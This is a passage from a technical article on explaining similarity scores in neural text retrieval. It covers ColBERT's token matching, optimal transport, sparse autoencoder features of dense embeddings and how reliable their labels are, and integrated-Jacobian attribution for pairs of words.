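A search engine can compute the document vectors in advance. In the 2020 experiments, ColBERT re-ranked 1,000 MS MARCO passages in 61 milliseconds, while a BERT network that processed each passage together with the query took 10,700 milliseconds. ColBERT's mean reciprocal rank (times 100) was 34.9, and the BERT network's was 36.0. When ColBERT searched the whole collection, it scored 36.0, compared with 18.7 for BM25.

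The real table has more rows than the query has words, because ColBERT always uses 32 query vectors. It pads short queries with BERT's mask token, which stands for a hidden word in BERT's training, and the encoder computes a vector for each mask token from the rest of the query. A query of five tokens therefore has 27 other vectors, which belong to padding and markers. The score also includes the best match for each of these. Khattab and Zaharia intended the padding to add new terms to the query or change the importance of existing ones, and they report that it is essential to ColBERT's effectiveness. According to *LEMUR* (2026), most such models still pad or cut queries to a fixed number of vectors. A display that lists only the words the user typed can therefore leave out most of the matches that make up the score.

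### Matching in both directions

Swapping the query and the document changes the score. In the kitten example, the highest values in the three columns are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7, which add up to 2.0. *BERTScore* (2019) uses both directions to evaluate generated text, such as a machine translation, against a reference text. As *WRDScore* (2024) sets out, it averages the best matches in each direction and combines the averages:

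recall = average over reference tokens of the best match in the candidate,

precision = average over candidate tokens of the best match in the reference,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If "kitten drinks" is the reference and "cat quietly slurps" the candidate, recall is 1.6/2 = 0.8, precision is 2.0/3 = 0.67 and F1 is 0.73. High recall means the candidate covers the reference well. Precision is lower because "quietly" has no close match in the reference. A reader can trace recall and precision to individual matches, but F1 is not a sum of matches.

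### What a transport plan adds

Both methods are greedy. They match each token to the most similar token in the other text, regardless of the other matches. Suppose the query is "court judges" and the document is "court adjourned", with similarities of (0.9, 0.1) for the query token "court" and (0.8, 0.3) for "judges". Both query tokens are matched to "court" in the document, and the average similarity is 0.85. If each document token could be matched only once, the best pairing would average 0.6.

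Optimal transport imposes a limit of this kind. It gives each text a total weight of 1, divided among its tokens, and looks for the cheapest way to move the weight of one text onto the other. Word Mover's Distance, which Kusner and colleagues introduced in 2015, applies this to word vectors:

distance = min Σ Tᵢⱼ cᵢⱼ,

where cᵢⱼ is the distance between word i of one text and word j of the other, and Tᵢⱼ is the weight moved between them. The plan T must send out all of each word's weight in the first text and deliver exactly the weight of each word in the second.

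In the kitten example, each query token has a weight of 1/2 and each document token 1/3. With 1 minus the similarity as the cost, the best plan is:

| | cat | quietly | slurps |
|---|---|---|---|
| kitten | 1/3 | 1/6 | 0 |
| drinks | 0 | 1/6 | 1/3 |

Multiplying each weight by the corresponding similarity and adding the results gives 0.63, compared with a greedy average of 0.8. The plan accounts for every token in both texts and shows how much each match counts, so a reader can see that "quietly" lowers the score. But it also matches "kitten" with "quietly", only because all the weight has to be moved. Unbalanced transport relaxes this requirement, and *Unbalanced Optimal Transport for Unbalanced Word Alignment* (2023) applies it to texts in which some words have no counterpart. Both versions require solving an optimisation problem for each pair of texts, which takes more computation than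 finding maxima.

Word Mover's Distance originally used the same vector for a word in every context, so a match between two vectors was also a match between two words. Lee and colleagues (2022) apply transport to contextual token vectors, the kind ColBERT matches with MaxSim. Opitz and colleagues cite Lee and colleagues' method as a refinement of greedy matching. Contextual vectors also depend on the surrounding words, so the alignment is harder to interpret.

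### Which words ColBERT matches

Formal, Piwowarski and Clinchant (2020) examined a simplified ColBERT, without markers or padding, in *A White Box Analysis of ColBERT*. They used 400 queries, each with up to 1,000 passages that BM25 had found. To measure a word's importance, they removed its matches from the sum and compared the new ranking with the old one. Removing rarer words tended to change the ranking more, although the correlation was modest (0.4 in absolute value). ColBERT had therefore learned something like BM25's preference for rare words, even though ColBERT's formula gives every query token the same weight.

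For "the symptoms of shingles", the agreement between the two rankings was 0.93 without "of" and 0.88 without "shingles", a surprisingly small difference. One likely reason is that "of" mostly matched "shingles" in the passages, so removing the row for "shingles" left another row with much of the same information.

Rare words also depended more on exact matches. In "causes of left ventricular hypertrophy", matching the same word rather than a different one raised the similarity by 1.62 for "hypertrophy" (summed over its word pieces), but only by 0.11 for "of". Common words often matched different words. In "when did family feud come out?", a query about a television show, "come" matched words outside the query 97 percent of the time, including "released", "july" and "rodgers". Formal and colleagues call such words synonyms in a broad sense, which fits "released" but not the other two.

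*An Analysis on Matching Mechanisms and Token Pruning for Late-interaction Models* (2024) also found that ColBERT gives more weight to words that occur in both texts and less to stop words. *Working Notes on Late Interaction Dynamics* (Edy, Conti and Macé, 2026) tested newer models and found a bias toward longer documents. In a causal encoder, each token's vector depends only on the tokens before it, so adding text to the end of a document leaves the existing vectors unchanged and gives every query token more candidates. The score can therefore rise but never fall. In the kitten example, adding a token with similarities of 0.2 and 0.8 would raise the score from 1.6 to 1.7. A list of matches would show the new match for "drinks", but not that the longer document had more chances to provide one.

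On a collection of 56,718 passages, the causal late-interaction model returned irrelevant passages that were much longer than the relevant ones. Two models that read text in both directions had this problem mainly at extreme lengths, and a causal model with one vector per text showed no significant length bias. The four models also differ in size and training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the scoring rule.

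Edy and colleagues also checked whether MaxSim loses useful information by ignoring all similarities below the maximum. For 201 queries on which one of the models failed, the lower similarities did not generally distinguish the relevant passage from irrelevant ones. An exception was a set of 15 queries about arguments, where the relevant passage had better similarities below the top matches.

### A match between vectors is not a match between words

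Opitz and colleagues warn that aligning token vectors is not the same as aligning the input tokens, because each vector also carries information from the rest of its text. Suppose a lawyer searches for "appeal dismissed" and finds "The court refused to dismiss the appeal". The display matches "appeal" with "appeal" and "dismissed" with "dismiss", the second pair with a similarity of 0.7. If that similarity would have been 0.9 without "refused to", those words lowered it by 0.2, but they don't appear in the list of matches. From the list, the lawyer may conclude that the court dismissed the appeal.

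A match that looks like a mistake can also make sense. For example, "of" may match "shingles" because the vector at "of" mostly records what the query is about. Formal and colleagues suggest that the vectors at common words hold the concepts in a text. They compared the vectors that the same token receives in different passages and found that these point in much the same direction for rare tokens but vary widely for common ones. The correlation between rarity and this consistency was 0.77. A match on a rare word such as "hypertrophy" is therefore closer to a match between words than a match on "of" is.

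Training for late interaction may make the vectors depend more on context. *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (Kulumba, Vimont and colleagues, 2026) studied models that recognise whether two scholarly passages have the same authors. The models started from the same encoder and used the same training data and loss, but some averaged their token vectors while others used late interaction. A passage by the same authors was among the first 20 results for 48.5 percent of queries with late interaction and 12.1 percent with averaging.

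The gap did not seem to come from what the encoders recorded about style, because simple predictors could predict features such as word length and punctuation equally well from both kinds of model, at every layer. Kulumba and colleagues then encoded a passage by different authors, replaced its vectors at one layer with those of a passage by the right authors, and let the remaining layers run. If the model then ranked the passages correctly, they concluded that the layer already contained the information needed to recognise the authors. The share of correct rankings passed 75 percent at layer 10 of 23 with averaging, but only at layer 16 with late interaction.

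Kulumba and colleagues explain this by how the encoder is trained. Averaging gives every token an equal share of the training signal, and the encoder has to preserve information about authorship in the mean. MaxSim concentrates the signal on the tokens it selects, so the encoder can keep refining individual vectors until its late layers. Early in training, the late-interaction model seemed to rely on layers 5 to 10, which the researchers interpret as a shortcut based on matching shared words. By step 5,000, it had shifted to layer 19 and above. If that interpretation is right, the model performs well partly because it stopped matching the words themselves, and the vectors it aligns have passed through many layers that add context.

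These results come from one encoder and 148 sets of passages. The description of the intervention also omits details that must affect the curves, such as which positions had their vectors replaced. Replacing the vectors at every position would make all later layers compute exactly what they compute for the right passage, so recovery would be complete at any layer. The layer numbers are therefore weaker evidence than the difference in search results.

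### What the exact sum allows

A ColBERT score is exactly the sum of its matches, including those of the padding and markers, even though the vectors are contextualised. As with SPLADE, removing a match from the sum changes the score by exactly that match's value, but removing a word from the text can also change the other matches. Tracing the score back to the words requires interaction attribution or a similar method.

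The sum also remains exact when a model weights query tokens differently, if the display includes the weights. Standard MaxSim treats every query token as equally informative, so *SmallReason-ColBERT* (2026) adds a component with only 129 parameters that learns such weights.

Some changes to the model make its highlights more convincing but separate them from the score. In *FGR-ColBERT* (Jarolím and Fajčík, 2026), three people marked the relevant parts of passages for 140 queries. Plain ColBERT's agreement with them (F1, times 100) was 51.7, though the paper does not explain how it turned ColBERT's similarities into highlights. The modified model reached 64.5, slightly above the 62.8 of the much larger language model that supplied its training labels. It passes the vectors through an extra network, which the ranking score does not use, and then finds the best query token for each document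 token. Its highlights therefore do not add up to the score. The network was also trained only on relevant passages, so it tends to highlight something even in an irrelevant one.

Storing fewer vectors to save space can also make the matches harder to interpret. ColBERT's index stores a vector for every document token except punctuation. *Simple Linear Corrections for Compression in Late Interaction* (2026) describes two models that store fewer. ConstBERT learns to convert the token vectors into a fixed number of new ones, and MetaEmbed adds learned tokens to the document and keeps only their vectors. A score can still be an exact sum of matches between these vectors, but a match no longer corresponds to a particular word.

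A list of matches is also more useful for explaining a hit than a miss. In an example from *Diagnosable ColBERT* (Remy, 2026), a search for "bartonellosis" misses a medical report that mentions only "CSD" (cat scratch disease, a form of bartonellosis). The table shows a low similarity between the two terms, but not whether the encoder failed to represent the disease in the query or the abbreviation in the report. Remy proposes mapping the token vectors into a reference space of known medical concepts, where a developer could check each term separately. If "bartonellosis" lies near the right disease and "CSD" doesn't, the developer should add training examples that explain the abbreviation. Remy reports that a tool of this kind helped in practice, but gives no measurements.

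### Matching statements instead of tokens

A language model can divide a text into short statements, and an encoder then embeds each one. Opitz and colleagues describe two versions. Hoyle and colleagues, in *Natural Language Decompositions of Implicit Content Enable Better Text Representations* (2023), generate hypotheses about a text, which can include things the text only implies. Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) use descriptions of the text's content at different levels of abstraction.

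Suppose one decision reads "The court dismissed the tenant's late appeal" and another "The judges threw out a landlord's appeal, which was late". A language model might divide each into three statements, with these invented similarities:

| | The judges rejected an appeal | A landlord appealed | The appeal was late |
|---|---|---|---|
| The court dismissed an appeal | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| A tenant appealed | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
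| The appeal was filed late | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.95 |

The best matches average 0.85. A lawyer can see that the outcome and the lateness agree, and that the lowest match concerns who appealed. Because the encoder processes each statement separately, the vector for "A tenant appealed" can't contain information about the lateness. This avoids much of the contextualisation problem, since each match compares two complete texts that the lawyer can read. But the 0.70 similarity is still an unexplained score from an ordinary encoder.

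More abstract descriptions can reveal matches between texts that are worded differently. In an example by Ravfogel and colleagues, a cavalry patrol rides into the town square of Greencastle during the American Civil War and captures enemy soldiers carrying letters. One description of this passage, "Military personnel thwarting an enemy's attempt to convey vital documents", could match a report of a similar raid in another war. Another, "The disruption of a communication exchange in a rural area", could also match a story about a broken telephone line in a village, and "rural area" is a questionable description of a town square.

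Such errors occur before the encoder runs. If the language model leaves out the reason for a dismissal, no match can show that reason. If it changes "refused to dismiss" to "dismissed", two decisions with opposite outcomes may match almost perfectly, with a clear but false sentence as the explanation. A reader can catch these errors by comparing the statements with the original text, but that takes time for long decisions.

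The method also takes more computation. Dividing a million decisions into ten statements each requires a million runs of the language model and ten million embeddings instead of one million. Comparing two decisions then takes 100 dot products. A firm could save computation by comparing statements only for the few results a lawyer opens, but a close match between two statements would then not show why the system had returned the decision.

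## Can a finished dense embedding be rewritten as sparse features?

A firm that has stored a dense embedding for each of a million decisions may not want to pay for a language model to divide every decision into statements. It can instead look for readable features in the embeddings it already has. The simplest way is to reuse BERT's language-model head, from which SPLADE gets its word weights. *What Are You Token About?* (2022) passes the finished embedding of a question or passage through such a head, which scores every vocabulary entry. For 71 percent of the questions, the top entry occurred in both the question and the passage that answered it, so even a dense search model seems to depend heavily on shared words.

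This technique, called vocabulary projection, gives words scores that don't add up to the similarity score. It also has no entry for an idea that takes several words to express, such as an appeal that fails because it was late. A dictionary of directions learned from the embeddings can include such ideas. *Learning and Evaluating Sparse Interpretable Sentence Embeddings* (2018) rebuilt each 500-number sentence vector from a few of 2,000 learned directions. Most recent work uses sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained to find the active directions in any new text.

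### From a dense vector to labelled features

A sparse autoencoder rewrites an embedding x in three steps:

u = W(x − b) + c,

z = u with all but its k largest entries set to zero,

x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ.

The first line is the autoencoder's encoder. It subtracts a constant vector b, which lies near the centre of all the embeddings, and then gives each of m features a provisional strength. The second line is top-k selection, which keeps only the k strongest features and drops any with negative strengths. The third line rebuilds the embedding from the features' directions d, which each have length 1 and together form the dictionary. If four features have provisional strengths of 0.7, 0.1, −0.3 and 0.5, and k is 2, the rebuilt vector is b + 0.7d₁ + 0.5d₄.

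Training reduces the squared distance between x and x̂ over many texts. This loss doesn't require features to be interpretable, but researchers hope that directions which can rebuild many texts' embeddings, using only a few directions for each, will correspond to recurring ideas. Older autoencoders penalized the total strength of the features instead of using top-k selection. *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* explains that this penalty also weakens the features that stay active, which makes the rebuilt vector less accurate.

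O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied the method to OpenAI embeddings of about 272,000 astronomy abstracts and 153,000 machine-learning abstracts. Their dictionaries had between 3,072 and 12,288 features, of which 16 to 128 were active in each abstract. To label a feature, GPT-4o compared the five abstracts that activated it most strongly with some that didn't activate it, and described what distinguished the first group. One feature, labelled "Critique or refutation of theories", was active in abstracts about what would follow if string theory lacked a certain kind of solution and about a lack of evidence for mass segregation in young star clusters. Those papers use few of the same words, so a list of shared words would probably miss the connection.

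A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, then tested each label. Given the label and an unseen abstract, it rated its confidence that the feature would be active. The median correlation between this confidence and whether the feature was active was 0.85 to 0.98 for astronomy, depending on the dictionary, and 0.65 to 0.71 for machine learning. Each feature was tested on only six abstracts, so the score for any one label is rough.

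### What the rewriting does to a similarity score

Call the second text's embedding y, its feature strengths w and its rebuilt vector ŷ. Each embedding equals its rebuilt vector plus an error, e for the first text and f for the second. Multiplying out the dot product gives four groups of terms:

| Group | Terms |
|---|---|
| Shared features | Σ zᵢwᵢ |
| Cross terms between different features | Σ zᵢwⱼ(dᵢ · dⱼ), for i ≠ j |
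| Bias | b · b + b · Σ zᵢdᵢ + b · Σ wⱼdⱼ |
| Reconstruction error | e · ŷ + x̂ · f + e · f |

Only the first group matches what most people would expect from a list of shared features. In the earlier example, one text activates only a feature for appeals and the other only a feature for lawsuits, so that group is empty. Ignoring bias and error, the whole score of 0.5 comes from a single cross term.

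Cross terms are unavoidable when a dictionary has more features than the embedding has coordinates, because the directions can't all be at right angles. Two texts with 64 active features each give 4,096 pairs of features, at most 64 of which pair a feature with itself, so small overlaps can add up. If every pair of different features had a dot product of just 0.01, two texts with 64 equally strong features each, and none in common, would have a cosine of 0.39. In a real dictionary, some overlaps are negative and cancel others out, but an explanation that lists only the shared features doesn't show how much remains.

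The bias matters less for ranking because, for a given query, b · b and the query's bias term are the same for every document, so only the document's bias term can change the order. The errors can matter more. In O'Neill and colleagues' astronomy dictionary, with 9,216 features and 64 active at a time, the error was about 12 percent of the embeddings' variance. The error vector was therefore typically about a third as long as the distance between a text's embedding and the average embedding (√0.12 ≈ 0.35).

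One solution is to divide the cross terms among the features. *Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations* measures how much feature i contributes to a sentence's embedding s by multiplying the feature's average strength by dᵢ · s. The formula also works for a pair of texts if y replaces s. The contributions zᵢ(dᵢ · y), together with b · y and e · y, then add up exactly to the similarity score. In the example, the first text's appeals feature contributes the entire 0.5. This method shows which features of the first text contributed to the score, but not what they matched in the second.

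The other solution, ranking documents by the shared features alone, gives a complete explanation, but of a different score.

### Five studies of different vectors

Researchers have applied such dictionaries to different kinds of vectors. *Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations* rewrites the token vectors inside three sentence encoders before pooling. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses the hidden states of a large language model. *Xetrieval* (Cai, Bai and colleagues, 2026) and *Explanations that Transfer* (Bouchacourt and Brison, 2026) rewrite finished embeddings, as O'Neill and colleagues did. This approach requires no access to the encoder's weights.

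| Study | Vectors rewritten | Retrieval quality | Effect of changing features |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Neill and colleagues | OpenAI embeddings | No benchmark | Search results changed as intended |
| *Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations* | Token vectors, then averaged | No test | No test |
| Jiang and colleagues | Hidden states of Llama 3.3 70B | Matched or beat other methods at finding texts with a stated property | Chosen features produce a new ranking |
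| Cai and colleagues | Embeddings from e5-large | Used to choose the number of active features | Scores and rankings changed |
| Bouchacourt and Brison | Embeddings from three models | Better on the training collection, mostly worse elsewhere | Features determine the score directly |

*Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations* trains a dictionary of only 64 features to rebuild the token vectors and predict grammatical labels. One feature responds mostly to numerals and another mostly to surnames. The average over a sentence's tokens may not be sparse, because 20 tokens that each activate five features could together activate all 64. Nouns, verbs and proper nouns contributed most to the embeddings. This finding is useful for studying an encoder, but a lawyer who learned that nouns accounted for a match would still not know what the decisions had in common.

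Jiang and colleagues run each text through Llama, rewrite the hidden state at every token using a dictionary of 65,536 features, and keep each feature's highest strength in the text. To find texts with a given property, they choose the features whose labels fit the query and add up their weighted strengths. This method does not explain an existing similarity score. For the query "model stuck in repetitive loop", dense embeddings returned a text about repetitive loops, while the features returned a text that kept repeating the same French words.

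Jiang and colleagues tested this on six collections of 10,000 texts each and used a language model to judge which texts were relevant. The method did best on chat responses and similar material, which resembled the autoencoder's training data. Relabelling the features with texts from two large datasets improved the results on collections similar to those datasets, so label quality affected the search as well as the explanation. Jiang and colleagues caution that sparse autoencoders, unlike dense embeddings, are not optimised for similarity.

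### How much retrieval quality survives

Bouchacourt and Brison report the most detailed measurements for ordinary search. They add a contrastive loss to the reconstruction loss so that a medical question and a relevant passage activate similar features. They then rank passages by the cosine between the sparse vectors. Since users would receive this score, the sparse vectors count as an inherently interpretable representation. The table shows search quality, measured over the first ten results and multiplied by 100, for the general-purpose encoder BGE and Google's Gemini embedding model.

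| Collection | BGE, original | BGE, 64 active features | BGE, 256 active features | Gemini, original | Gemini, 64 active features | Gemini, 256 active features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CURE (used for training) | 53.1 | 57.1 | 60.5 | 52.8 | 58.1 | 59.9 |
| NFCorpus | 38.2 | 31.9 | 35.6 | 42.2 | 33.0 | 37.4 |
| MIRIAD | 77.2 | 68.8 | 73.9 | 84.9 | 76.3 | 80.5 |
| Bioinformatics | 27.0 | 22.5 | 28.1 | 51.4 | 39.8 | 44.8 |
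| Biology | 12.7 | 8.3 | 10.1 | 32.9 | 20.6 | 26.4 |
| Medical sciences | 27.8 | 22.7 | 29.1 | 52.5 | 39.6 | 47.9 |

The improvement on CURE comes from training on its relevance labels, not from sparsity. For BGE, a dense control without the contrastive loss scored 7.5 points lower than one with it, and no better than the original embeddings. On the five collections absent from training, Gemini lost between 4 and 7 points with 256 features, while BGE lost quality on three and gained slightly on the other two. With 64 features, which are easier to read, both models lost quality on all five.

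Bouchacourt and Brison describe the concept-based search system of Park and colleagues as competitive with sparse search models on MS MARCO.

Ranking by sparse vectors makes each match easy to check. For the question "What is the impact of kidney stones on quality of life?", Bouchacourt and Brison compare the passage ranked first, which answers the question, with an irrelevant one ranked sixth. They list the four features that best separate the two passages. Multiplying each feature's strength in the question by its strength in a passage gives its contribution to the score:

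| Feature label | First passage | Sixth passage |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of life | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Kidney stones | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Kidney disease | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Pandemic impact | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Total of these four | 0.59 | 0.42 |

These four features account for about three quarters of each score, and there are no cross terms because the ranking never uses the dictionary's directions.

The features can also help explain a poor ranking. One question was about which laboratory tests newborns need while taking retinoids, which are drugs related to vitamin A. A passage about acne patients ranked fourth because it repeatedly mentioned laboratory monitoring, although its "infant health" feature was zero. The passage with the answer ranked only 23rd. It named the specific blood tests but didn't use the words "laboratory" or "monitoring", and the features for those ideas were inactive. A developer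 could conclude that the system had failed to connect specific tests with laboratory work in general.

### Do the features change the ranking?

If a feature matters to a search model, changing it should change the results. O'Neill and colleagues took 100 literature searches and, in each query, set one active feature to zero and activated an inactive one. A language model compared the top ten results before and after the change, then picked the changed features from five options. When the altered queries had a cosine similarity of 0.75 to the originals, it was about 20 percent more accurate than when another language model had rewritten the queries in words.

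The experiment shows that users can steer a search with the features, though it used only features with very reliable labels. It is weaker evidence about why the original results appeared, because adding a direction associated with black holes to a query should bring up papers on black holes whether or not that feature had mattered before.

Cai and colleagues instead test explanations of individual scores. Their method lists the features that are active in both the query and the document. They remove those features' directions from the document's original embedding and recompute the cosine. Similarity fell on all seven datasets. It rose when they kept only those directions, and also when they removed the directions of features active only in the document.

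Some of this follows from the geometry. Suppose the query is (1, 0) and the document is (0.6, 0.8), so their cosine is 0.6. Removing the document's first coordinate, which it shares with the query, lowers the cosine to 0. Removing the second instead leaves (0.6, 0) and raises the cosine to 1. Features that make up the query will tend to behave like the first coordinate, whether or not their labels are accurate. The comparison with an ordinary sparse autoencoder is more informative. Removing Cai and colleagues' features lowered the scores more on average than removing the same number of the autoencoder's features, so their method had found directions that were more important in the encoder's embeddings.

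The new method finds features by making a document's implicit content more explicit. Small networks use the document's embedding to predict the embeddings of its summary, its purpose and a set of questions and answers about it. The autoencoder then extracts features from these predicted embeddings as well as from the original. For a question about Marx's account of profit, the ordinary autoencoder explained a match using labels such as "Detailed explanations of concepts". The new method gave the much more useful label "Surplus value and capitalist profit".

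The feature about surplus value was active only in a predicted embedding, not in the document's original one. The removal test changes the original embedding, so it still supports including such features, but it tests the whole set of directions together and doesn't show how much this feature contributed by itself. Adding the similarities of the predicted embeddings to the original score also improved e5-large's average search quality from 61.5 to 64.2. This gain came from dense vectors, so it doesn't show that the sparse features preserve search quality.

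Cai and colleagues also tested whether features affect whole rankings. They used 30 percent of the queries to find features that relevant pairs shared more often than irrelevant pairs, then tested those features on the other 70 percent. Weakening them reduced search quality on most datasets. Strengthening them maintained or improved search quality, while strengthening the same number of other features reduced it. The exception was a collection of tweets.

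The separate test queries avoid a problem that Bouchacourt and Brison criticise in an earlier steering experiment by Kang and colleagues (2025), which used the relevant documents both to choose the features and to measure the improvement. However, the rankings in Cai and colleagues' experiment came from rebuilt embeddings, so the results may not apply fully to the search model's original rankings.

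### Would another training run find the same features?

Features that influence a score may still not be the only way to describe it. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same language model and data, changing only the random starting values. With a dictionary of about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B, only 30 percent of the features recurred across runs. Top-k autoencoders, the kind used in most of the embedding studies, varied more than those trained with a penalty on feature strength. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up a model's vectors, but not a complete list of the features the model uses.

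In the example with a cosine of 0.5, whether the explanation lists a shared feature could depend on the training run. One run might learn separate directions for appeals and lawsuits, and the explanation would then list no shared features. Another might learn a single direction halfway between them, perhaps labelled "court proceedings", which both texts would activate with a strength of 0.87. This shared feature would contribute 0.75, and the errors would contribute −0.25. The contributions add up to 0.5 in both explanations.

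Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, offer a partial reply. They estimated, for several models and dictionary sizes, how likely each feature was to reappear in another run. The stable features carried most of the information needed to rebuild the vectors and preserve the model's predictions. Unstable features individually had little effect and mostly responded to rare surface details of the text. Some of them came from a small group of directions that every run found but divided up differently, as the two runs above divide the same plane.

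This makes the objection less serious for large, stable features, but a developer has to train several dictionaries to identify them. Both papers also study the internal vectors of language models. Features from a finished embedding, which has to summarise a whole text in one vector, could be either more stable or less stable than those.

### Readable features from random networks

Labels that pass a test may also reveal little about what a model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights. In many settings, the labels' test scores and the reconstruction quality were similar to those for trained models. A plausible reason is that a random network still gives different vectors to different words, so a feature can respond to a particular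 word and receive an accurate label even though the network has learned nothing.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) kept the language model but set part of the autoencoder to fixed random values instead of training it. These versions were only 3 to 8 percent worse than fully trained autoencoders at predicting properties of a text from five features. A version whose dictionary could change slightly from its random starting values preserved the language model's predictions as well as fully trained autoencoders of one standard type, and sometimes better.

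The embedding studies have begun to include such controls. Cai and colleagues found that their features had more accurate labels than the features of an untrained autoencoder, and Bouchacourt and Brison found theirs easier to interpret than the original embedding coordinates. Neither control replaces the text encoder with a random one, as Heap and colleagues' test would require. The experiments that change rankings answer the objection better, because a feature can be readable without affecting search.

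### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

A language model that labels a feature sees only a few of the texts that activate it. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a feature that responds to "Tom", but only after "Hello". If the dataset contains "Tom" only in that context, the label will probably omit the condition and still score perfectly in a test on the same dataset. In an informal check using text patterns generated from the labels, about half the labels were almost perfect, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

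Testing a label on new texts can reveal the problem. *SAGE* (2025) uses a language model that proposes a label, writes texts to test it and revises it. In one case the feature seemed to respond to negative contractions, but "won't" and "don't" failed to activate it, so the model narrowed the label to the ending of "can't". *SAEExplainer* (2026) examined a feature whose published label was about web development. Texts written to fit that label didn't activate the feature, because it responded to the programming language Dart. Another feature, supposedly for third-person singular verbs, responded to the word "Hates" in film titles.

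Labels can also be too narrow, since they usually describe the texts that activate a feature most strongly. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), 85 percent of the texts that the labels predicted would activate a feature did so, but the labels identified only 64 percent of the texts that activated it. *FADE* (2025) found that a slightly inaccurate label may still fit a feature in a small dictionary but fail for the more specific features of a large one. Stronger language models wrote better labels.

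For text embeddings, Bouchacourt and Brison tested labels written from CURE on all six medical collections. With BGE and 64 active features, the correlation between predicted and actual activation was 0.44 on CURE and between 0.23 and 0.33 on the other collections. Five medical experts did much better on 30 features, but these were sampled from the 60 with the highest interpretability scores. The experts' combined judgments were right for 27 of 30 passages, with a correlation of 0.81.

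The label "pandemic impact" is probably too narrow. The kidney-stone question activates this feature although it doesn't mention a pandemic. The feature may respond to the effects of any health problem on people's lives, which would make the match sensible. A doctor who saw only the label would look for a mention of a pandemic in the passage.

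## Which pairs of words produced a given score?

A doctor who doubts the label "pandemic impact" may want to know which words in the question and the passage raised the similarity score. Interaction attribution is meant to show this by dividing the score among pairs of words, one from each text.

The division is exact if the encoder only adds up fixed token vectors. Suppose one text consists of "kitten", with the vector (2, 0), and "sleeps", with (0, 1). The other consists of "cat", with (1, 0), and "wakes", with (0, −1). The two embeddings are (2, 1) and (1, −1), so the similarity score is 2 − 1 = 1. The dot products between individual tokens add up to the same number:

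| | cat (1, 0) | wakes (0, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| kitten (2, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| sleeps (0, 1) | 0 | −1 |

The pair "kitten" and "cat" adds 2 to the score, while the pair "sleeps" and "wakes" subtracts 1. Deleting "sleeps" would raise the score to 2, as expected from its row. *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (Eberle, Büttner and colleagues, 2020) shows that the score from any linear encoder can be divided exactly among pairs of words in this way.

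In a transformer, however, "sleeps" also changes the vector at "kitten", so its influence isn't confined to one row. Malkiel and colleagues (2022) try to deal with this by using gradients and activations to find the important words in each text, then matching them across the two texts. This saliency matching gives a readable list of word pairs, but their values don't necessarily add up to the score. Integrated Jacobians and BiLRP aim to divide the whole score among word pairs.

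### Dividing an embedding among its words

The difficulty arises even in a very small non-linear encoder that represents each token by one number and multiplies the numbers together. If "very" is 2 and "late" is 3, the embedding of "very late" is 6. Setting either number to zero reduces the embedding to zero, so each word seems to account for all of it. Multiplying each number by the embedding's derivative with respect to it also gives 6 for each word (2 × 3 for "very" and 3 × 2 for "late"), which adds up to 12 instead of 6.

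Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017 for models with a single input, avoids counting the product twice. It follows a straight line from an uninformative reference input, here (0, 0), to the actual text, (2, 3). Along this line, the derivative with respect to "very" equals the value of "late", which rises from 0 to 3 and averages 1.5. Multiplying this average by the total change in "very", which is 2, gives a contribution of 3. "Late" also contributes 3, so the contributions add up to 6.

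Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*, extended this to models that compare two texts. For a text a and a reference r, the contribution of token s to coordinate k of the embedding is

cₖ(s) = Σᵢ (aᵢ − rᵢ) × average of ∂eₖ/∂xᵢ on the line from r to a,

where i runs over the numbers in the token's vector and eₖ is the embedding's coordinate k. A Jacobian is a table of the derivatives of every output with respect to every input, so the table of averages is called an integrated Jacobian. Doing the same for the second text gives contributions c′ₖ(t), and the value for a pair of tokens is

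A(s, t) = Σₖ cₖ(s) c′ₖ(t).

If the second text is "quite slow", whose words have the numbers 1 and 2, its embedding is 2 and each word contributes 1. Each of the four entries in the two-by-two matrix is then 3 × 1 = 3, and they add up to 12, the product of the embeddings 6 and 2.

### The terms left over from the reference

The matrix adds up to 12 only because the reference has an embedding of zero. In general, the contributions of a text's tokens add up to the difference between its embedding and the reference's. Multiplying two such differences gives

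[e(a) − e(r)] · [e(b) − e(r′)] = e(a) · e(b) − e(a) · e(r′) − e(r) · e(b) + e(r) · e(r′),

and only the first term on the right is the similarity score.

Möller and colleagues use a row of padding tokens, as long as the text, as the reference. An ordinary encoder gives padding a nonzero embedding. Suppose two texts have a score of 0.8, their scores with the reference are 0.3 and 0.2, and the reference has a score of 1 with itself. The matrix then adds up to 0.8 − 0.3 − 0.2 + 1 = 1.3. A program can compute the extra terms, but they involve the reference, so they don't belong to any pair of words from the two texts.

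The exact version of the method removes these terms by subtracting the reference's embedding from every text's embedding. This moves the reference to zero, where the cosine is undefined, so Möller and colleagues also replace the cosine with the dot product. Both changes alter the scores, and the model needs further training to recover.

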